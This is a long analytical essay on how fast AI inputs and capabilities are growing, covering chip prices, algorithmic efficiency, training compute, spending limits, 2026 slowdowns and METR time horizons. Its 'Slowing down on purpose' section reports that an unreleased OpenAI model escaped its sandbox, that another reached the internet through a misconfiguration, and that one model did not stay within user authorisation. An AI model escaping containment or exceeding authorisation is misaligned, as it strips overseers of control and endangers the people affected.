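Production of AI chips is growing. If the quantity rises 3.3-fold a year (a rate of 1.19) and performance per dollar improves at Epoch AI's rate of 0.40, then w is about 0.34, and each doubling of the quantity cuts the price of computation by about 21%. If growth in the quantity slowed to a rate of 0.4 a year, the price would fall at 0.13 a year under Wright's law, but still at 0.40 under Moore's law.

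This calculation treats AI chips as a separate product, but they are made in the same factories as other advanced chips, and much of the relevant experience comes from making chips of every kind. That may be why the AI boom has not made the price of computation fall much faster than before. This shared experience would also soften the effect of a slump in AI spending, because chip makers would keep learning from other products.

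### One device after another

Computer makers also kept changing which technology they were improving. A relay has a moving contact, which limits how fast it can switch. Vacuum tubes have no moving contacts, but they are bulky, run hot and burn out. Transistors are smaller and need much less power, and the integrated circuit let manufacturers make many of them at once. By the early 1970s, manufacturers could fit a whole processor on a single chip, called a microprocessor.

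Each device gave engineers a new set of improvements to make as the gains from the previous one were running out. β in the growth equation can therefore be high for each device but much lower for computing as a whole. An engineer who had estimated β from vacuum tubes alone would have expected progress to fade soon.

Bloom and colleagues considered whether, across the economy, new technologies could make up for the rising difficulty of improving old ones. If they did so fully, constant research effort would produce constant growth in overall productivity. Instead, growth per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century. New technologies have therefore not fully made up for the difficulty, though they may have done more for computing than for most fields. The eighteenfold rise in chip research does not show whether they did, because it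 covers only the microprocessor era and not the earlier changes of device.

The replacement of old devices by new ones explains how progress could continue past the limits of any one device, but it does not explain a constant rate, since successors do not arrive on schedule. Their irregular arrival fits the large differences between decades in Nordhaus's data. It also means that the trend can falter when an old device reaches its limits before a new one is ready. Guzey and colleagues note that nobody knew in advance that transistors would make the earlier devices obsolete. The sequence looks orderly now partly because people study computing as an example of a technology in which new devices kept replacing old ones.

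The most recent such changes in AI were the moves to GPUs and then to tensor cores. Designers can make most of these gains only once. A chip that already devotes most of its area to multiplication has little area left to convert. Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to as few as four, which leaves room for only two more halvings. After that, AI hardware will again depend on better transistors or a new kind of device, and there is no guarantee from past progress that one will be ready.

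### Roadmaps and targets

None of this explains why research effort grew at just the rate needed to keep transistor counts doubling every two years. One plausible answer is that the industry was aiming for that rate. Bloom and colleagues mention that research programmes often treated the doubling as a goal. Companies may have set the target first and then hired as many researchers as they needed to meet it, which would explain the eighteenfold rise in research effort.

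A shared target is especially useful in chip making because no company can shrink transistors alone. A chip maker needs new materials and machines from its suppliers at the same time, and a supplier that finishes years early has nobody to sell to. The American industry's association began a national roadmap in 1992 to coordinate this work. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1997, and the first International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors followed in 1998. The international roadmap set out the technologies the industry would need up to 15 years ahead. Companies that trusted this forecast invested to meet it, which made it more likely to come true.

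The roadmaps cannot have started the trend, since the price of computation had been falling quickly for more than forty years before the first one. They could make progress steadier by preventing one late supplier from delaying everyone else, but they could not make the physics easier or the factories cheaper. A roadmap also stops coordinating companies once they doubt that the others will follow it. The trade publication HPCwire reported that the final edition of the international roadmap expected shrinking transistors further to become uneconomical in 2021, even though it maintained that Moore's law would continue for some time.

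AI developers have no comparable joint plan. They compete and keep many of their methods secret. Their closest equivalent is scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that predict how a model's errors will fall as developers add computation and data. A company can use them to justify a larger training run before paying for it, much as a chip maker could use the roadmap to justify a new factory. But scaling laws do not coordinate suppliers or set dates. Cunningham and colleagues also note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers now add after the initial stage, remain largely unpublished. Steady improvement in AI therefore depends more on each company's willingness to keep raising its budget than it did in chips, where a shared schedule gave companies a reason to invest together.

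## How fast algorithms have improved

An algorithm that halves the computation a task needs is worth as much as a computer at half the price. Over most of computing's history, better algorithms contributed somewhat less than better hardware in the typical field, and their gains were far less even. Recent estimates of algorithmic progress in AI are much higher, from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, but much less certain than the figures for chips. Some of the gain may depend on the growth of training compute.

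### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and tracking the least computation anyone has needed to reach it. For example, if the least training compute needed to score 70% on a test was 9 units in 2020, and a better-designed model needed only 1 unit in 2022, then efficiency rose ninefold in two years. That is threefold a year, a logarithmic rate of ln(9)/2 = 1.10, or a doubling time of about seven and a half months.

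Researchers can also hold computation fixed and compare scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025 used about as much computation in training as its GPT-3 of 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To express that gap as a reduction in computation, researchers have to estimate how much more the older design would have needed to reach the higher score. Anson Ho estimates the gain at two- to fivefold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

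Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a level of performance that some model has already reached. It is fairly easy to observe, but it includes advantages that only followers have, such as copying a leader's methods or training on the output of its model. Frontier progress is what better methods add to the most capable models. It is harder to measure because nobody trains an outdated design at today's largest scale for comparison. Hanson's claim concerns levels that no AI has reached yet, so frontier progress is more relevant to it.

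### The record before large language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) compared software and hardware gains in fields such as game playing, physics simulation and the factoring of large numbers. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. If hardware improved at Nordhaus's average rate of 0.45 a year for the price of computation, algorithms improved at about 0.2 to 0.45 a year. Chess programs, for example, gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and about half of that came from hardware.

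The rates differed greatly between fields. Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions, while some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation used in planning, doubled in speed every year. Grace warned that mixed integer programming had attracted attention because it improved fast. Even for logical formulas, surveys that picked their problems afterwards showed much faster progress than the competitions. She therefore advised readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic.

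Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced this bias by including every problem important enough to be discussed in at least one of 57 textbooks. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. A simple sorting method takes about n² steps for n items, and a better one takes about n × log₂(n). The better method takes about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and 50,000 times fewer for a million.

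Nearly half the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone found a way around a number of steps that grew exponentially. The typical rate depended heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
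| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only on problems of about a trillion items. So even for one fixed set of algorithms, the rate of improvement depends on problem size.

Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent improvements, averaging 1.44 per algorithm family after the original algorithm. Grace found fairly smooth curves from year to year. Both can be right, because Sherry and Thompson don't count tuning that makes a program twice as fast without changing how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Grace also measured whole programs, often on many problems. In the logic competitions, the overall gain was an average of widely varying gains on individual problems. Progress in AI could also look smooth if it is averaged over many uneven gains and no single advance dominates.

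The pace also slowed over time. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms could not be improved further, that the easy discoveries had already been made, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods. They studied only exact algorithms, so the slowdown may not apply to neural networks.

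### Estimates for neural networks

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that developers in 2019 could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the training compute. For language models, Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023. They estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

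Both figures are now out of date. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and another group of colleagues combined scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Their main method gave an improvement of sixfold a year, and two alternatives gave tenfold and twentyfold. The same month, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated catch-up progress at 16- to 60-fold a year.

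| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Logarithmic rate | Range of gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 0.54 | not stated |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models before fine-tuning, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.1 | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1.8 | 2–50× |
| Scher | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2.8–4.1 | 2–200× |

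Scher's range accompanies his forecast of about twentyfold improvement over the following year. In February 2026, Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between twofold and fiftyfold. All these central estimates exceed Nordhaus's average rate for hardware, and the later ones also exceed the rate in his fastest decade.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher also included post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. The early reasoning models alone improved results on some tests as much as using about ten times the training compute would have. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls them as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer,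 the 2017 design behind most of today's language models.

Catch-up progress also benefits from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model but would not have helped the developer who got there first.

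Small samples add further uncertainty. For each score on a benchmark index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low training compute. The lines in his average gave annual gains from ninefold to 30,000-fold. The steepest line extrapolated a full year's gain from models released within a seven-month span. Scher's weighted average was 57-fold, but it drops to about 25-fold without that line, so his median of 16-fold is safer.

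Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, first objected that a few inefficient models drove the results. He withdrew that claim after Scher removed them and the median stayed the same. Shah still thought the method probably overstated catch-up, partly because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks and because training compute excludes the extra computation that reasoning models use when answering. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. He forecast that, on Scher's measure, the computation needed to match one of DeepSeek's models would fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026.

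The lower estimates also have problems. Ho's 2024 model assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. If companies with better methods also train larger models, gains that had another cause can be wrongly attributed to the passage of time. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower, and Ho called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

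### A few changes, larger at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the individual changes that made language models more efficient to train. Ho and colleagues had estimated the total gain at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small Transformers and undid the later refinements one at a time. Most refinements improved efficiency less than twofold. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, improved efficiency 7.9-fold, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested raised the total to only 76-fold.

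They then trained both designs at a series of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the error in predicting text, 1.9 is the part of that error that no model can remove, C is training compute, and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Setting the two curves equal shows that this ratio more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

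Extended to the training runs of 2023, the curves give a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. Under a rule from 2020, a developer with ten times the computation would have made the model about 5.4 times as large and used only 1.9 times as much text. Later work found that both should grow about 3.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the better balance together account for 88% of the total gain.

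The total is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the estimate extends the LSTM curve across about five orders of magnitude in compute. Changing the gap between the exponents by up to a quarter gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two changes account for most of the gain across that range, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more certain than the total.

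This progress is lumpier than Hanson's picture of many small advances suggests. At the scale of 2017, the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as a plain LSTM, which is over four years of progress at the rate estimated in Ho's 2024 paper. The rest of its advantage arrived gradually as developers trained larger models. One large advance can produce years of smooth improvement, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that many small ideas produced it.

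The measured rate of improvement also depends on which older design is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern Transformers that use the same design but ever more training compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year. It doesn't rise relative to simpler Transformers, because the modern design halves the compute needed at every scale.

### How much comes from data

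Ho doubts that new designs alone can explain a tenfold efficiency gain each year. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the explanation is better training data. Qwen3, a recent model, was trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and test-style questions, while the older Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Llama 2 can probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect a closer match between training data and tests.

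In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. They report in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two together made it about 15 times as efficient, less than the 44 times that multiplying the gains would give. The combined gain works out to 1.57-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.45, which is the same as Nordhaus's average for hardware. The experiment left out post-training and synthetic data, and its small scale means it would miss much of what newer designs contribute.

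Patel and Han also suspect that the gains from better data shrink in larger models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs but a large one can spare, and strict filtering may leave so little text that a large model has to train on the same text many times. If they are right, their experiment overstates how much data matters in frontier models, as well as understating how much design matters.

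### What scale does to extrapolation

If savings grow with scale, the terms in the formula for effective compute are not independent, and slower growth in training compute also slows efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model is wrong on this point. They consider an extreme alternative in which a better algorithm brings no further gain until developers have enough training compute to exploit it.

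Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a reply from August 2026, estimates the size of the effect from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute rose. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations per training run, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months. Over five years, the faster rate yields a gain of roughly 380-fold and the slower rate 25-fold. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer, so projecting it forward assumes another advance of that size. Forethought adds that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the dependence on scale. They credited mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, with a constant twofold saving, while other studies found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with compute.

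In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances it reviewed took a great deal of computation to develop and validate. A method that looks mediocre in a small test may be excellent in a large one, so researchers with little computation could miss it. Larger training runs may likewise reveal new kinds of improvement, in which case the past rate of progress could underestimate the future rate.

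Some evidence suggests that progress can continue without much larger training runs. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily than scale. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast post-training improves, because companies publish too little about the computation they use for it. For pretraining, a forecaster who expects compute to keep growing can reasonably project a threefold improvement a year. One who expects compute to level off should start nearer the fixed-compute rates of 0.45 to 0.64 a year, which are within the range hardware has already shown.

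## Spending, training compute and the limits on both

Since 2020, developers of leading language models have increased training compute about fivefold a year. The amount of computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.5-fold a year, so most of the increase came from bigger budgets. Budgets that grow this fast will run into limits within a few years, and in 2026 some companies also began to slow down on purpose.

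### Training compute since 1952

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems. Between 1952 and 2010 it doubled about every 21 months, a logarithmic rate of 0.39 a year. The price of computation fell at an average logarithmic rate of 0.45 a year, so budgets for these systems can hardly have grown. Around 2010 the doubling time shortened to less than six months, a rate of 1.46, as researchers took up deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The paper found no jump in compute at the transition, only faster growth, and moving the transition date from 2010 to 2012 barely changes either rate. The earlier rate is less certain because it comes from only 19 systems.

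Training compute jumped in late 2015, when large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models of the time. At the rate of the preceding years, that growth would have taken between one and a half and three years. The first of these models was AlphaGo, Hanson's test case for a lump. Sevilla and colleagues presume that corporate budgets made the jump possible. If so, AlphaGo was partly a lump in spending. Compute for the largest models then doubled about every ten months, more slowly than for ordinary ones. But Sevilla and colleagues decided partly by intuition which models to count as large, and they warn that the slower growth may be noise.

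Short data series have led people to both overestimate and underestimate the growth of training compute. Using data on 15 systems, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 in 2020 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Compute for the leading language models has since grown about 10,000-fold.

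In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The fivefold rate is better established for the first half of the decade than for the past year, because companies now disclose little about their newest models and Ho thought training compute had grown little in the year to February 2026.

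The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly than the compute used in training runs. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), their performance rose 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold and their power needs doubled. Training compute can grow faster than the performance of the largest machine if developers train for longer, use several sites for one model or switch to lower-precision number formats.

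| Quantity | Growth per year | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 0.39 |
| Training compute, ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 1.46 |
| Training compute, largest models, 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 0.84 |
| Training compute, leading language models since 2020 | 5× | 1.61 |
| Cost of training leading language models | 3.5× | 1.25 |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 0.92 |
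| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.5× | 0.40 |

The rates for cost and for performance per dollar add up to 1.65, close to the 1.61 for training compute. The match is partly luck, because the rates cover slightly different years, but it suggests that spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute.

### Comparing like with like

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, its rate is 1.10. Effective compute then grows at

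1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71 a year,

which is 15-fold a year, or a doubling every three months. In its fastest decade, the price of computation fell at 0.74 a year. AI's inputs therefore seem to be growing almost four times as fast as computing ever improved, which would break the past-range reading of Hanson's claim.

But total compute, unlike the price of an operation, also rises with spending. Excluding spending, the rate drops to 1.50 a year, with 0.40 from chips and 1.10 from algorithms. Nordhaus's 0.74 leaves out algorithms, which in Grace's six fields brought gains 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. If that ratio held in Nordhaus's fastest decade, hardware and algorithms together improved at 1.1 to 1.5 a year. The technology behind AI would then be improving about as fast as computing did in that decade, with hardware improving more slowly and algorithms improving faster.

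The total performance of leading AI supercomputers can also be compared with that of earlier record machines. The Top500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since June 1993, when the leader performed about 60 billion operations a second. The leader in June 2013 performed 34 quadrillion, a growth rate of 0.66 a year. By November 2024 the leader performed 1.7 quintillion, a rate of only 0.35 a year since 2013. At 0.92 a year, the leading AI supercomputers have grown about 1.4 times as fast as the record machines of 1993 to 2013. The Top500 test uses 64-bit numbers and the AI figures 16-bit ones, so the levels are not comparable, but the growth rates roughly are. The difference in growth is much smaller than the first comparison suggests, and AI companies achieved their faster growth by nearly doubling what they spent on each new machine every year.

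### How long budgets can grow

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are the largest buyers of AI hardware. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), their combined capital spending, which goes mostly on data centres and the chips inside them, exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. As of October, they planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. The midpoint is about 78% more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025.

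If the four companies' spending keeps growing by 78% a year, it will rise from $730 billion to $1.3 trillion in 2027, $4.1 trillion in 2029 and $13 trillion in 2031. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so they would be spending a tenth of it within five years, or about six months later if world output grows by 5% a year in money terms. The world invests only about a quarter of its output, and that also has to pay for houses, roads and power stations. Growth in AI spending therefore has to slow well before it reaches a tenth of world output, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

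The companies have started to need outside money. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash in the third quarter than they brought in. Google's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $24.5 billion a year earlier to minus $9.1 billion. Its parent company, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and its share price fell 13% in one day after the results. The spending does bring in revenue. Google's cloud sales more than doubled in a year, and Amazon's grew by 39%. Lenders and shareholders may therefore keep funding the companies for a while, but companies that depend on outside money can't keep increasing investment without regard to returns.

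Spending is forecast to keep growing in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the large data-centre companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion that year, which would leave them $163 billion short of cash. That upper figure is only about 59% above the four companies' plans for 2026, and the implied growth is lower if Bank of America counted more than four companies.

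Slower growth in capital spending would soon slow growth in the supply of computation. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The recent rate is close to the 2.7-fold growth expected from a 78% yearly rise in spending and a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar. If spending grew by only 20% a year and performance per dollar kept improving at the same rate, the computing power of new chips would grow 1.8-fold a year.

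AI developers' budgets have risen faster than those of the data-centre builders. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI committed to roughly $50 billion of computation in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

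A developer's computation can grow faster than the world's total supply only if the developer takes a larger share of it. A developer that uses 5% of the world's AI computation, and increases its use fivefold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, would double its share every year. Its share would reach 80% after four years, and its use could then grow little faster than the total. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to face this limit within a few years. It adds that supply could grow fast enough to keep up with them only with dramatic economic changes, because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. This limit would slow the growth of training compute well before AI spending reached a tenth of world output.

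### Time, power, memory and data

Developers have also increased training compute by letting each run last longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months by around 2027. Longer runs than that make little economic sense, because chips and methods improve while the run is going on. Suppose a developer has fixed a release date and starts training T years before it, using the best chips and methods available at the start. If these improve at a combined rate g, the effective compute of the finished run is proportional to

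T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. With g at 1.50, the best length is eight months, close to Epoch AI's nine. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth in training compute becomes about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster than before.

Those chips need electricity. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used about 300 megawatts. Doubling that every year gives about 950 megawatts in November 2026, and Epoch AI's dashboard describes the largest AI data centres as approaching a gigawatt, so the trend has held. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extends it to June 2030, when the leading machine would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and use 9 gigawatts, enough electricity for about nine million American homes. According to the paper, chip production and budgets could probably reach that scale, but power may be short at any one site. Developers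 could get around this by spreading a training run over several sites, but they would have to send data between them.

Computing performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year, a rate of 0.29, so more efficient chips would let a site with a fixed power supply add computation at less than a third of the recent pace. New sites also take time to build. Epoch AI estimates about two years for a gigawatt-scale data centre. The largest known site, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year, slightly below the earlier trend, though another company may finish a larger site first. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

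Memory shortages may also slow growth in computation. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They can't quickly build new factories, and switching existing ones to high-bandwidth memory leaves less capacity for ordinary memory. Shortages raise memory prices, so part of any increase in AI spending goes to the memory makers' profits instead of more computation. Measured capital spending could therefore keep growing for a time while growth in computation slowed.

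Training data are a different kind of limit, because spending more money adds little to the supply of human writing. If compute grows fivefold each year, keeping the best balance between model size and data requires 2.2 times as much text each year, or 56 times as much after five years. The supply of human writing grows far more slowly than that. Developers can train on the same text several times, generate artificial text, or turn to reinforcement learning. These methods let them keep using more compute, but the extra compute may not help as much as it did with new text.

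### Longer thinking when a model answers

Reasoning models do more computation for each answer, and Toby Ord argues that the gain from this is partly a one-off. Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over every later use, but they pay for longer thinking with every question. The increase was easy at first because models did very little computation per answer. If a developer raises that amount a hundredfold in one year and then has to wait for the world's supply of computation to grow at 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold), the next hundredfold increase takes five years, even with no growth in the number of users.

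If this argument is right, progress should fall back towards its earlier rate after the first burst. Epoch AI's measurements are the best evidence against it so far. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. If there had been only a single jump, the yearly gains would have shrunk again by now.

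The reply is incomplete, since developers may have kept increasing the thinking time over those two years. Settling this would require measuring progress at a fixed cost per answer. There is some reason to expect progress by that measure too. If chips and algorithms together cut the cost of a given answer at a rate of 1.50 a year, an answer that needs a hundred times as much computation falls to the old price in about three years, though the algorithmic part of that rate comes from training and may not carry over fully to use. Ord's argument is therefore convincing about the first burst of improvement, but it implies that gains from longer thinking will then continue at the pace at which computation gets cheaper and more plentiful.

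### Slowing down on purpose

Some of the delays of 2026 followed security incidents rather than problems with cost or supply. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the stop lasted less than a month.

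In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, nearly two months later.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and the delay is still in force. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Smaller research runs continue. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend the delay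 if he is not satisfied with security by January.

Outsiders can do little to check this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that new Anthropic models went on sale on 9 November, during the delay. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something.

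If growth resumes at its old rate after a six-week postponement, the trend is delayed by six weeks but its slope doesn't change. At fivefold growth a year, that delay reduces training compute at any given date by a factor of 1.2. A rule that applies to every new model could change the slope. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes such a rule, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help make future models more capable. Amodei also wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a new generation normally took six months and all work on the next one stopped during the wait, 14 days would slow progress by about 7%, and 60 to 90 days by 25 to 33%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models.

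Others want a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that American companies are not far enough ahead of Chinese ones to wait that long without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei calls such a pause infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how far AI may surpass people in *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

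So far the companies have delayed particular models and training runs but have not given up growth in computation. The four big buyers planned to spend almost the same amount in October as in July, before most of these announcements, and Microsoft cut its plan because of late deliveries. The new data centres will be available whenever the developers decide to use them, so a voluntary slowdown could end much faster than one caused by a shortage of chips or power.

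## Measured AI capabilities and their recent rate

Nordhaus could express progress in computing in dollars per calculation. The ability of an AI model has no such natural unit, so researchers have to choose a scale, and the same progress can look moderate on one scale and explosive on another. The time horizons METR (2026) published in January are an example. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025, and its Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. The horizon grew by 2.4 minutes a month in the first period and by 29 minutes a month in the second, twelve times as fast. But its doubling time only fell from 5.7 months to 3.7 months, which is about 1.5 times as fast.

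A logarithmic scale makes the time horizon easier to compare with the price of computation, but it also treats an increase from three minutes to six as equal to an increase from three hours to six. The two may not be equally hard to achieve, so whether AI progress looks steady or accelerating depends partly on the choice of scale.

### Four decades of chess ratings

No general measure of AI reaches back seventy years. METR's series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and the longest version of the ECI starts in December 2021. The longest record of how well AI programs perform comes from chess, where ratings follow the Elo system. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

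1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 57%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 points a year, and that the gain was smooth from year to year except in the last five years of her data. She estimated that about half of it came from hardware, but the figures behind that estimate are very noisy. If the computers got faster at Nordhaus's average rate, each doubling of their speed added a little under 40 points. Ratings therefore grew roughly linearly while speed grew exponentially.

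The rating scale is logarithmic, since each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Progress looks very different when measured as a share of points won. Against a master initially rated 400 points higher, a program that gained 50 points a year would score 9% at first, 50% after eight years and 91% after sixteen.

Chess is good evidence for Hanson's view that AI improves much as computing has. But it is one game with fixed rules, and progress across all the tasks people do could be much less regular.

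### How METR builds the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) expresses AI ability in human working time, a unit meant to be easy to understand. METR's current set has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

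METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and get the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

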